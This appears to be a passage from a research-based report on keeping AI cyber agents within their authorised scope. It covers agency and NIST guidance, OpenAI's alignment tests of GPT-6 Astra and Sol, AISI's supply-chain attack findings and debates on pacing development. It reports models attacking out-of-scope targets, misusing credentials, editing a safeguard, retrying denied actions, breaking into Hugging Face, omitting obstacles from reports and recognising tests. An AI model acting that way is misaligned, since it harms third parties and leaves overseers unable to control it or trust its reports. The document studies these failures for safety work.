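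The agencies also want a person to approve high-impact actions in advance, such as resetting a system, opening a connection to an outside network or deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

After the break-in at Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its advice on minimum permissions and human approval. In October, NIST and two US security agencies published practices for organisations that train or evaluate agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that these include least privilege, single-use infrastructure, and strict lists of permitted network connections. The practices also include designing controls on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in them.

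NIST's separate work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. NIST published the proposal on 5 February, accepted comments until 2 April and received more than 600 responses.

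On 27 October, NIST followed with ten design principles, which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The system should keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle.

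NIST plans to build example systems from commercial products and publish a detailed practice guide. Its cyber security centre, the NCCoE, still lists the status of the project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, as "Soliciting Comments". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.) In the meantime, companies can apply the principles and the older identity standards.

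### Open-ended goals and the "allow" button

The retailer's contract is easy to turn into rules because it is specific, but much other work is harder to specify. If a manager asks an agent to find out why sales fell last month, nobody knows at the start whether the answer lies in the prices, the customer complaints or the server logs. There are also many tools to choose from. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that counted 177,436 publicly available agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. The manager can give the agent broad access to everything it might need, or permit less and risk the agent having to stop partway.

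One answer is to start with narrow permissions and let the agent ask for more, but someone then has to spend time considering each request. An agent that asks constantly can teach its user to click "allow" by reflex. NIST compares this to an attack in which criminals send someone login requests until the person approves one without thinking. When users approve by reflex, the record contains their consent to actions they never really considered. An agent may also ask its user for a password, and supplying it lets the agent act under the user's identity.

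The content of a request matters as much as the number of requests. Suppose the test agent asks an employee, "Allow connection to the settlement system?" The question does not mention that the system belongs to a bank or that the agent would use the payment software's credential. An employee might reasonably assume the connection is a routine part of the test.

Surapani and colleagues list what a system should establish about each tool call:

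- whose authority the agent is using, and for what task
- how that authority reached the agent
- which system the action will affect
- what limits apply
- what evidence will remain for a later audit

An approval request based on this list would show that the test agent is requesting to use the payment software's credential on the bank's system, but is authorised only for the shop's server. The employee could then see that the retailer has no right to approve the connection. Software should draw these facts from the request and the permission records, because a summary written by the agent could repeat the agent's mistake about who owns the system. Surapani and colleagues also want people to be able to intervene while the agent is working and contest the result afterwards, which a single approval at the start does not allow.

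NIST points to pre-approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce approval requests. If a person approves a plan covering 190 of an agent's 200 tool calls, only the other ten need separate approval. This works well for predictable tasks. For open-ended tasks, a plan broad enough to avoid interruptions may grant the broad access the controls were meant to prevent.

### What narrow permissions cost

Narrow permissions also make agents less useful, and the agencies accept this openly. Until security practices mature, they want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

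Their restriction to low-risk tasks suits cyber security poorly. Searching a live server for ways to break in is risky and sensitive, so a company that followed the advice strictly could not use agents for much of the work that Daybreak supports. In its July statement, the Australian Signals Directorate called agents a potential "force multiplier" for defenders and advised organisations to begin with lower-risk uses before expanding. This approach is easier to defend than a flat rule because it lets a company widen an agent's access as evidence accumulates.

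Permissions that are too narrow can also weaken security. An employee who has to wait a week for an agent's access may give the agent their own password instead. NIST similarly argues that consumers will keep sharing credentials unless the secure option is also the easy one. Temporary access helps. When someone approves an agent's request to restart a server, for example, the company could grant permission that expires automatically after ten minutes.

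A commenter on NIST's post objected that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access. More detailed permissions can solve part of this problem. For example, the company in the agencies' scenario could let its update agent change program files but not logs. But nobody can write a rule in advance for every situation in which a normally harmless action would do damage. A test that causes no trouble at three in the morning could take the retailer's shop offline during its busiest sale. The agent's own behaviour therefore still matters within its permissions. NIST also warns that even a tightly restricted agent may exploit flaws or stray credentials to gain more access, so its behaviour affects whether the restrictions hold.

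## The case for training models to stay within their authority

An agent's own behaviour matters within its permissions, and it matters more if the agent is skilled enough to get round them. OpenAI therefore gives training the main role. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, calls model alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend) "the primary lever" against misaligned behaviour and monitoring an additional layer. OpenAI uses monitoring to find a model's shortcomings, which helps it train the next one, and to stop some of the bad actions that training failed to prevent. When OpenAI rated Astra as Critical, it set a goal of models so well aligned that they never trigger the monitors.

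A developer might choose this order because of how training and monitoring affect the number of missed actions, N × p × (1 − d). Training lowers p, the share of actions that are out of scope, wherever the model runs, including at companies that set permissions carelessly and don't monitor it. Monitoring can only raise d, the share of those actions that people or software catch, and a more capable model may lower d again. OpenAI accordingly holds that its monitors cannot replace good alignment as capabilities increase.

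The goal is for the monitor never to raise an alarm, but an absence of alarms may mean either that the model is behaving well or that the monitor is missing bad behaviour. OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, so an absence of alarms is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it used to be. The company therefore needs tests to establish whether the training has worked.

### The criminal user and the overreaching model

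OpenAI names two ways a model this skilled could cause severe cyber harm. A malicious person could use it to attack somebody, or the model could take an unauthorised action when nobody involved wants an attack. Vetting and refusals address malicious use. For unauthorised actions, OpenAI wants a very high standard of alignment first, backed by safeguards that quickly detect and contain harmful actions.

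Training has to teach something different for each route. A model can learn to refuse a criminal who asks for an exploit. But the retailer's test agent is supposed to look for ways to break in, so teaching it to refuse more often would make it useless. It has to learn to attack the retailer's systems and not the bank's, even though the technical work might be identical.

Prompt injection falls between the two, because the user is honest but an outsider writes text meant to redirect the agent. Gray Swan, which tests AI systems against attack, tried 1,810 such attacks on Astra and Sol. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Astra, compared with 27% against Sol.

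OpenAI has described the training only in outline. The model works through many examples of how the company's principles apply to real situations, including how to apply common sense when using tools. OpenAI also made its grading more careful during reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. A grader that checks only whether the task is finished will reward an agent for bypassing restrictions to finish it. OpenAI's training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions.

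### What staying in scope asks of a model

OpenAI sets out the behaviour it wants from its models in a public document, the Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the revised document has five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users guide the model's work within the limits set by both.

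Faithfulness here requires working out what an instruction was meant to cover. Suppose the retailer tells its agent to "test everything the shop depends on". Taken literally, this includes the bank's settlement system, but a model that reads intent would recognise that the retailer probably meant its own equipment. OpenAI attributes misbehaviour in coding work mostly to models being too eager to finish and reading instructions too permissively, treating an action as allowed unless someone has unambiguously forbidden it. The retailer needs an agent that assumes an action is forbidden unless it has been authorised.

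A model can also go wrong by relying too much on its own idea of what people want. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by thezvi, quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants. The model may point out that a user might regret an action, but it should not treat its prediction as the user's decision. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company does not want models to autonomously pursue even its own goal of benefiting humanity.

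Staying in scope also means treating a refusal as final. If an agent's request to connect to the bank is refused, it may stop or look for a safer way to do its job without the bank, but it must not reword the request and send it again. According to thezvi, the revised document adds that the model should not get around a prohibition through delegation or indirect action, so the agent also must not create a helper to make the connection.

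When authority is unclear, the model should ask or offer a safer alternative. It should support attempts to oversee, correct or shut it down, and report signs that oversight has failed. These behaviours add to the approval requests that users may start approving automatically.

The Model Spec also tells the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a test, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise. But users can now override the general principle of controlling side effects. That seems reasonable for a user's own systems, but not for anyone else's.

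thezvi approves of much of the revision but complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. He also regrets that the document's list of risks now puts misaligned goals and execution errors under one heading. The difference matters for scope. An agent that mistakes the bank's system for part of the shop needs better information about who owns what, while one that knows whose system it is and connects anyway needs different training.

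According to Channel NewsAsia, OpenAI admits that its current models still fall short of the revised document and is looking for ways to train the five values into them more deeply.

### How OpenAI tested Astra

OpenAI built several tests of whether a model respects limits, and ran both Astra and Sol on them.

| Situation | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
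| A second model has just refused to approve a command | Retrying much the same command, or bypassing the reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| A workplace system returns a warning or denies access | Looking for another way to do the blocked thing | 64% | 19% |
| A very hard hacking task has an off-limits target nearby | Mounting a substantial attack on that target | 55.4% | 0% |
| A message board urges the agent to act improperly | Following the board's instructions | 52% | 0% |
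| Workplace tasks combine vague instructions with complex permissions | Causing an unauthorised or harmful outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% |

The reviewer in the first test is part of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It checks certain commands before they run, and when it blocks one, it tells the agent not to try anything substantially similar. Each run began right after such a refusal. Nearly all of Sol's failures were retries, though in 0.3% of runs Sol exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. Astra never tried to get past a denied approval.

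Astra did less well when the refusal came from its environment. In the test with workplace warnings, it still looked for a way round in about one run in five. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI thinks other safeguards would have stopped many of the attempts. Even so, a model that has learned to obey its official reviewer may treat an ordinary "access denied" message as an obstacle to get round.

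OpenAI designed the hacking test after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, the benchmark those agents had been working on, and planted a second, easier route to the answer in the surrounding infrastructure. The model was supposed to leave this decoy, or *honeypot*, alone however often it failed at the real problem. Astra left the honeypot alone, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. Cheating is a common problem in such tests. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

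The company has published different figures for Sol on this kind of test. The announcement of the Critical rating gives 56%, close to the table's 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort. The Tribune's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra model with advanced alignment and autonomous computing capabilities* quotes a launch statement giving 48%. Each source gives zero for Astra. All the figures are for models without production safeguards, so they do not show how often customers would have seen such attacks from Sol.

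In the last test in the table, both models did better when OpenAI gave them a written policy on when to ask for approval. Sol's rate of bad outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8%. Astra's was only 3.4% without the policy and fell to 3% with it, as one would hope if training had already taught Astra most of what the policy contains.

OpenAI has some evidence that this behaviour generalises. It built the tests with the reviewer and the workplace warnings after Astra had finished training, and did not train Astra on environments designed to resemble the honeypot test. But it warns that finding no violations in two or three particular situations does not show that the model will respect every limit elsewhere.

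A model that passes every test may still fail in use. If it completes n independent test runs without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as roughly 3 divided by n, at the usual 95% confidence level. A clean record over 300 runs is therefore compatible with one failure in 100. The earlier worked example needed an agent that left its scope no more than once in five million actions. To show that by testing alone, a developer would need about 15 million representative actions without a failure.

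### What Astra did with ordinary coding work

In its largest test, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that employees had already given to Codex, cut each conversation off at a certain point, and had Astra and Sol each produce the next turn. Software simulated the tools' responses. A monitor then looked for misaligned behaviour and graded its severity. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

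Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, compared with 73 for Sol. Neither received any at level 4, which is for behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. Astra also received milder flags on fewer tasks, 13.62% compared with 19.46% for Sol.

One of Astra's flagged cases resembles that of the retailer's test agent and the bank credential. A user asked Astra to find out why some notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a running service's credential without the user's explicit permission and used it to read messages as that service. In another case, a user asked for emergency changes to go live from an unreviewed version of the code. A safeguard prevented this, so Astra changed the safeguard. Astra was also flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, an unwelcome exception given its intrusion skills.

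Astra's rate is about one serious flag per 1,600 tasks. At a million tasks a day, that would be more than 600 serious flags a day, although OpenAI cautions against applying its internal figures directly to outside use. The total would also return to Sol's level if people used Astra for a little over twice as many tasks.

The monitor judged behaviour from the chain of thought, and Astra's chain of thought is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Some of the improvement could therefore be a fall in detection. But this could explain the whole improvement only if the monitor's detection rate for serious misbehaviour were less than half as high for Astra as for Sol.

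### The UK AI Security Institute's result

AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra and found that it carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, published on 28 September). A supply-chain attack tampers with software in order to reach the people who rely on it.

Each run imitated a difficult cyber security challenge in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* explains that Astra learned that earlier attempts had failed. Other language models simulated the results of every tool call, so nothing Astra did could reach a real network or person. AISI had also switched off the cyber classifiers that normally block this kind of activity.

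Nobody asked the models to attack outside software. Astra nevertheless completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra sometimes deceived the simulated developers of that software.

OpenAI's system card for Astra included earlier results from AISI. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When AISI ruled out the internet more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. Clear instructions made the behaviour about 30 times rarer, which fits OpenAI's diagnosis that models assume too much is allowed. But a company running 1,000 similar tasks with clear instructions would still expect about four such attacks.

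In a subset of runs that were more likely to produce out-of-scope behaviour, Astra's chain of thought included consideration of scope every time, so ignorance of the limits does not explain what it did. It often asked for permission, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. The reply was an automated instruction to use its best judgement, which Astra sometimes took as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

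"Use your best judgement" is a poor answer to a request for permission to attack someone, and a person who gave it would share the blame. But a clear yes would not have authorised the attack either, because the software belonged to neither the user nor AISI. Astra improved on Sol by learning to ask for permission, but it had not reliably learned to check whether the person answering had the right to give it.

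### How both results can hold

OpenAI found that Astra stayed in scope far better than Sol, but AISI found that Astra left its scope more often. Missing safeguards cannot explain much of the difference, because OpenAI's honeypot test also ran without the production safeguards. The missing safeguards matter mainly when applying either result to the product customers use, where classifiers and monitors might stop an attack the model had begun.

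The tasks differed more. In OpenAI's test, the forbidden target was part of the evaluation's infrastructure and contained the answer. Attacking it looks like cheating, which Astra's training had penalised in many other tasks. In AISI's test, the target was third-party software on what appeared to be the open internet. Even a model that had thoroughly learned not to steal answers could treat an outside project as a legitimate means of solving the problem.

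The two tests also measured different things. OpenAI counted substantial attacks whether or not they succeeded, while AISI's 29.2% covers only completed attacks, so it depends on both how often a model starts an attack and how often it can finish one. To illustrate with invented rates, if Sol started an attack in 42% of runs and finished 15% of those, it would complete attacks in 6.3% of runs. If Astra started one in only 36.5% of runs but finished 80% of those, it would complete attacks in 29.2% of runs. A more restrained model can therefore complete almost five times as many attacks if it is much more skilled.

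Astra is certainly more skilled, as AISI's hardened range showed in December. Help Net Security reports that the models which solved the range formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools.

Skill is probably not the whole explanation, though, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in various kinds of unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models, and much of that activity falls short of a completed attack. The results suggest that staying in scope is not a single trait that training increases across the board. Astra seems to have become much more careful in the situations OpenAI tested, while still overreaching in some others that its new skills make possible.

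### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day AISI published its result, Reuters reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in the company's internal tests. Punto Informatico links the decision to the kind of behaviour that AISI had seen in GPT-6 Astra.

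Critics of relying on training can point out that OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model only weeks earlier, yet the successor it then trained did not stay in scope reliably enough to be released. Restraint evidently does not carry over automatically from one version to the next. A defender of OpenAI's approach can answer that the company made staying in scope a condition of release and gave up a planned product when the model did not meet it.

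OpenAI later released a different successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares its performance with that of GPT-6 Astra because no 6.1 version of Astra had reached customers. The system card, which thezvi quotes, reports that the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. Managers who rely on an agent's reports to learn when it was blocked have reason to be concerned about such omissions.

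### When a model recognises a test

All these results could be misleading if models behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research, an outside group that looks for deception in AI models, found that Astra's reasoning expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At Astra's maximum effort setting, the figure was 50.6%. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

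A model's beliefs about whether it is being tested could bias results in either direction. The usual objection to good results is that a model might behave well only while it believes someone is grading it, in which case OpenAI's zeros would make Astra look safer than it is. A model might also attack a target because it believes the target is fake, in which case AISI's result would make Astra look more dangerous than it is. Astra often considered in its reasoning whether AISI's environment was a simulation, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in it. AISI treats this as the main limitation of its findings.

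In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it unlikely that suspicion stated in the reasoning explains the improvement, but it does not rule out suspicion that Astra never wrote down.

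Realistic tests reduce the problem but don't remove it. OpenAI had another model pick out the real continuation from each pair of original and simulated ones. It mistook Astra's simulated version for the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Yet only 0.76% of the original conversations showed awareness of evaluation, so either Astra detected that the simulation was somewhat artificial, or it is more likely to treat a conversation as a test than the models that did the original work.

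A model that recognises a test may still behave badly in it. In the honeypot test, Sol reasoned about how the honeypot was built, but attacked it in more than half of the runs. GPT-6.1 Astra also failed OpenAI's tests badly enough that the company withheld it.

The reply to the doubts about AISI's result is stronger. AISI points to earlier security incidents in which other developers' models wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated, and then took out-of-scope actions. In July, during one of AISI's own evaluations, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet, across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and Sol took the other two. If a model attacks whenever it thinks a target is fake, real systems are safe from it only if it never mistakes a real target for a fake one. The Model Spec's instruction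 to treat side effects as real, even in an apparent test, is meant to prevent this error.

A failure in a test is usually better evidence than a pass because it shows that the model can produce the behaviour under some conditions, which people can then investigate. A pass is weaker evidence the more readily the model recognises tests. thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, so its similar alignment scores are weaker evidence of restraint than its predecessor's.

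## Should capability wait for oversight, or do defenders need capable agents now?

If good test results become weaker evidence of restraint as models improve, a developer can wait for better evidence before building a more capable model. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic now favour some version of this. Others argue that, whatever careful developers do, criminals will get agents that can break into systems, so defenders need agents that are at least as skilled and free enough to respond in time. Those who want to wait are mostly worried that developers will lose control of their own agents, while the other side is more worried about attackers using them.

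### Slowing down without stopping

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI progress should slow enough for safety work to keep up. Employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* that July. Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that by August all the frontier companies had settled on the mild word "pacing", but that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

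Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, treats the size of the risk as something that developers can change by how they build. He proposes a law with five parts, which InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) summarises:

- Companies assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as the risks of releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the most advanced models.
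- Independent evaluators work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
- A newly trained frontier model waits 60 to 90 days before it helps to build later models.
- The authorities can block training or use when a model's capabilities pass set limits and its safeguards have not improved to match.

The waiting period is for models that help to build better models. If each new model speeds up work on the next, development could outrun the people supervising it. Amodei compares the wait to a reactor's control rod, which "limits the speed of the AI automation loop", as quoted by Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four rounds of this a year, and a 60-day wait about six. Anthropic is trying a voluntary wait of 14 days, which would allow 26 and so limits very little by itself. (Training also takes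 time, so the real numbers would be lower in each case.)

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, made a related proposal on 30 November that developers should show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). To cross the first threshold, a developer would mainly need to be able to monitor its model reliably.

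Altman and Brockman suggest comparing models across companies by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that typically gives the correct next piece a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower figure. Perplexity is a poor guide to K, the set of actions an agent can take, because it leaves out the agent's tools and credentials. OpenAI would use it alongside other evaluations, which a threshold for cyber skill would need.

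Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to stop developing AI. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Amodei thinks a full pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he expects great benefits from it. Some critics find their position far too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that Anthropic's example can lead the industry to safety, because he considers even its best practices "woefully inadequate".

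### What a safety case contains

If developers must show that they can control their systems before making them more capable, they need an agreed way to show it. Many proposals use the *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries, including car making and healthcare, have since adopted it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extended the idea to AI companies, which would have to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release.

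A safety case for the retailer's test agent might start with the claim that the agent will not harm any system outside the shop during the two-week test. Three claims could support this: the agent has no network route to other systems, it would stay in scope if it found one, and staff would stop it in time if it went out of scope. Each claim needs evidence, such as a network test or trial runs, and an argument for why that evidence is enough. The claim about staff also needs a time limit, because stopping the agent after an hour would be too late if it could copy the customer database in ten minutes.

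People can easily leave out the argument that connects evidence to a claim. Feakins and his co-authors criticise an AI example for supporting the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly with evidence. The retailer would make the same mistake if it wrote "300 clean trial runs" under its claim without explaining why 300 were enough or why the trials resembled the real shop.

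OpenAI published its first guidelines for safety cases on 29 September. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they cover reinforcement learning but not the later use of the model, and have three parts. For alignment, developers should avoid rewarding cheating, track how often a model recognises tests, and set the rate of recognition that blocks further progress. For containment, developers should have partly trained models attack the training environment, then close any gaps this reveals. For monitoring, they should keep records that nobody can alter, and use live alerts that call a person and automatically pause the affected run.

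OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, lists safety cases among the company's new processes. The company also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before it reaches customers.

### Why critics doubt that the method carries over

OpenAI itself calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and expects it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each level of AI capability brings new complexity.

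An aircraft engineer can reason from a design whose parts and stresses are well understood, but an AI developer has to discover much of a model's behaviour through testing because it isn't designed part by part. Feakins and colleagues point out that planes are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not because test planes don't crash. They argue that most AI safety cases so far come at the end of development and rest on the developer's failure to find anything dangerous.

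They nevertheless think the older methods can work for AI if developers identify hazards from the start and keep updating the safety case until they retire the system. OpenAI's guidelines go part of the way, covering training but not deployment. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, is more sceptical. He thinks safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues share his concern about what safety engineers call "paper safety", in which a company produces an impressive document to justify a decision it has already made.

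An agent with strong cyber skills may look for gaps in the sandbox that isolates it. The fact that a sandbox contained one model is therefore weak evidence that it will contain a more skilled successor. A developer would have to test the sandbox again for each model, ideally before training has made the model skilled enough to escape.

Outside review could make paper safety less likely. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will test four claims:

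- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not provoke it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The claim about internal use depends heavily on the one about monitors, because a clean record means little if the monitors couldn't have detected an attempt. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't ask it to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

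### What OpenAI and Anthropic have paused

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes how the company has paced development in practice, through several pauses that followed the Hugging Face break-in and the first signs that Astra might be Critical.

| What OpenAI paused | For how long | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the break-in, until each type of work qualified | Stricter security controls |
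| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Stronger, freshly tested research environments and wider monitoring |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security standard | From 7 August, with a significant number of workloads still paused on 18 August | Each workload had to meet the standard |
| The largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements, with smaller runs first to check behaviour and safeguards |

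These pauses were selective. Some Astra training continued under the stricter controls, and OpenAI moved safety research to the new environments first. On 1 September, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI set the conditions for restarting and judged for itself when it had met them. The largest run restarted ten days after the company announced the hold.

OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting training and testing of its most capable models. An agent had used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. It is less clear when this pause ended, though the later release of GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that some training had resumed. By 18 November, OpenAI believed that frontier training should take place without live internet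 access. It separately decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but hoped to use the same underlying model for further training.

Anthropic has also delayed initial training of its next frontier model, from November to January, to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, InfoCom reports. Amodei said that no security incident had caused the delay. More than 100 staff are due to join the dozens who have already moved to work on alignment, security and monitoring. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile blog post, reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress in January. It also reports that the company has halted general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse.

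Anthropic's share price rose about 9% on the day of the announcement. A one-day rise can have many causes, but investors evidently did not treat a six-week delay as a disaster.

### The case for teaching agents to attack

The strongest argument against waiting starts from the economics of cybercrime. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that a shortage of skilled hackers has long protected most computer systems, because attackers save their best people for valuable targets and use crude automated tools on everyone else.

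An attack is worth trying when the chance of success multiplied by the gain exceeds the cost of the attempt. In an invented example, breaking into a small firm earns a criminal $2,000. If an expert's time costs $5,000, the attack loses money even when it succeeds. If an agent can try for $5, the criminal breaks even with one success in 400 attempts. Even an unreliable agent could therefore make thousands of previously ignored firms worth attacking.

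Zhuo and colleagues assume the attacker is a technically skilled criminal who wants money, is short of staff and has no help from a state. Such a criminal can run an open-weight model and remove its trained refusals, so safeguards at OpenAI or Anthropic make little difference. Defenders therefore need to know which weaknesses an agent would exploit, and the best way to find out is to have agents attack copies of the defenders' systems first.

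They propose three safeguards:

- **Staged release.** Developers test each version of an offensive agent and assign it to a tier that determines where and how it may operate.
- **Controlled environments.** The agent works only in audited cyber ranges that imitate real systems, have no route to the public internet, and keep logs that reveal any tampering.
- **Separate defensive agents.** Developers turn the offensive agent's findings into repairs and tests, and use them to train other agents that only detect and fix flaws. They can release those agents widely while the offensive one stays in the range.

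Zhuo and colleagues also consider whether criminals will find agents too unreliable, and reply that early phishing kits were unreliable too but still made money. They acknowledge that AI progress might stall, but answer that a security plan that depends on slow progress could fail after one sudden jump in capability. The same answer applies to a plan that depends on developers agreeing to slow down.

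Events since February have supported their forecast but changed its implications. They described training agents to find unknown flaws as "underexplored", and the best score they listed for producing inputs that trigger flaws in large software projects was 28.9%. Astra has since found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system. Defenders no longer need to persuade anyone to build agents with this skill, but they need access to them and working safeguards. The July break-in raises doubts about the controlled environments in particular, because OpenAI's agents were in a test environment when they attacked Hugging Face.

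### Defence faster than a person can approve

Attackers' speed gives defenders a different reason to want capable agents. In *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Balsillie Papers, 2026), Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani consider an electricity grid that may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to prevent wider failures. A procedure that requires human approval takes minutes or longer, a mismatch they call the *governance latency gap*.

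Their solution is to move the human decision earlier. Before an attack, the operator defines an *autonomy envelope*, the set of actions the defensive agent may take without asking. In the grid example, the agent might be allowed to isolate part of a computer network or block suspicious traffic, but not to change the settings of the relays that protect physical equipment. Each permission has a time limit, and the system has a safe state to fall back to if something goes wrong.

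A second rule determines when the agent must ask a person. It does so if any of four conditions holds:

- It has acted alone for longer than a set time.
- Its confidence that it has identified an attack is too low.
- The estimated risk of the action is too high.
- The likely effect on other organisations is too large.

While the agent waits, it can take only a reduced set of actions. Operators will get constant requests if they set the limits too strictly and will miss dangerous actions if they set them too loosely. An attacker might also exploit these limits by faking signs of a break-in so that the agent shuts off part of the network.

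The proposal has no experimental support yet. Yazdinejad and colleagues built their grid example to illustrate the problem, and they describe fully agentic defence as largely conceptual or at an early stage. Most systems in use still follow rules people wrote in advance. The Australian Signals Directorate called agents a potential force multiplier for defenders but is cautious about introducing them.

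Zhuo and colleagues want agents with offensive skill, but confined to cyber ranges. Yazdinejad and colleagues want agents that are free to act on live networks, but isolating a network segment doesn't require offensive skill. Neither paper supports the broader claim that defenders need agents that combine offensive skill with freedom to act on live networks.

### Who gains more from an extra year

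Suppose defenders get a new skill from the leading developer's models nine months before criminals get it from open-weight models. If the leader waits three months and the makers of open-weight models don't, the defenders' head start falls to six months. But if those makers depend on copying the leader's models, criminals also get the skill three months later, and the head start stays at nine months. Companies can copy a model partly by training on its outputs, which is called *distillation*, and Amodei wants tougher measures against it.

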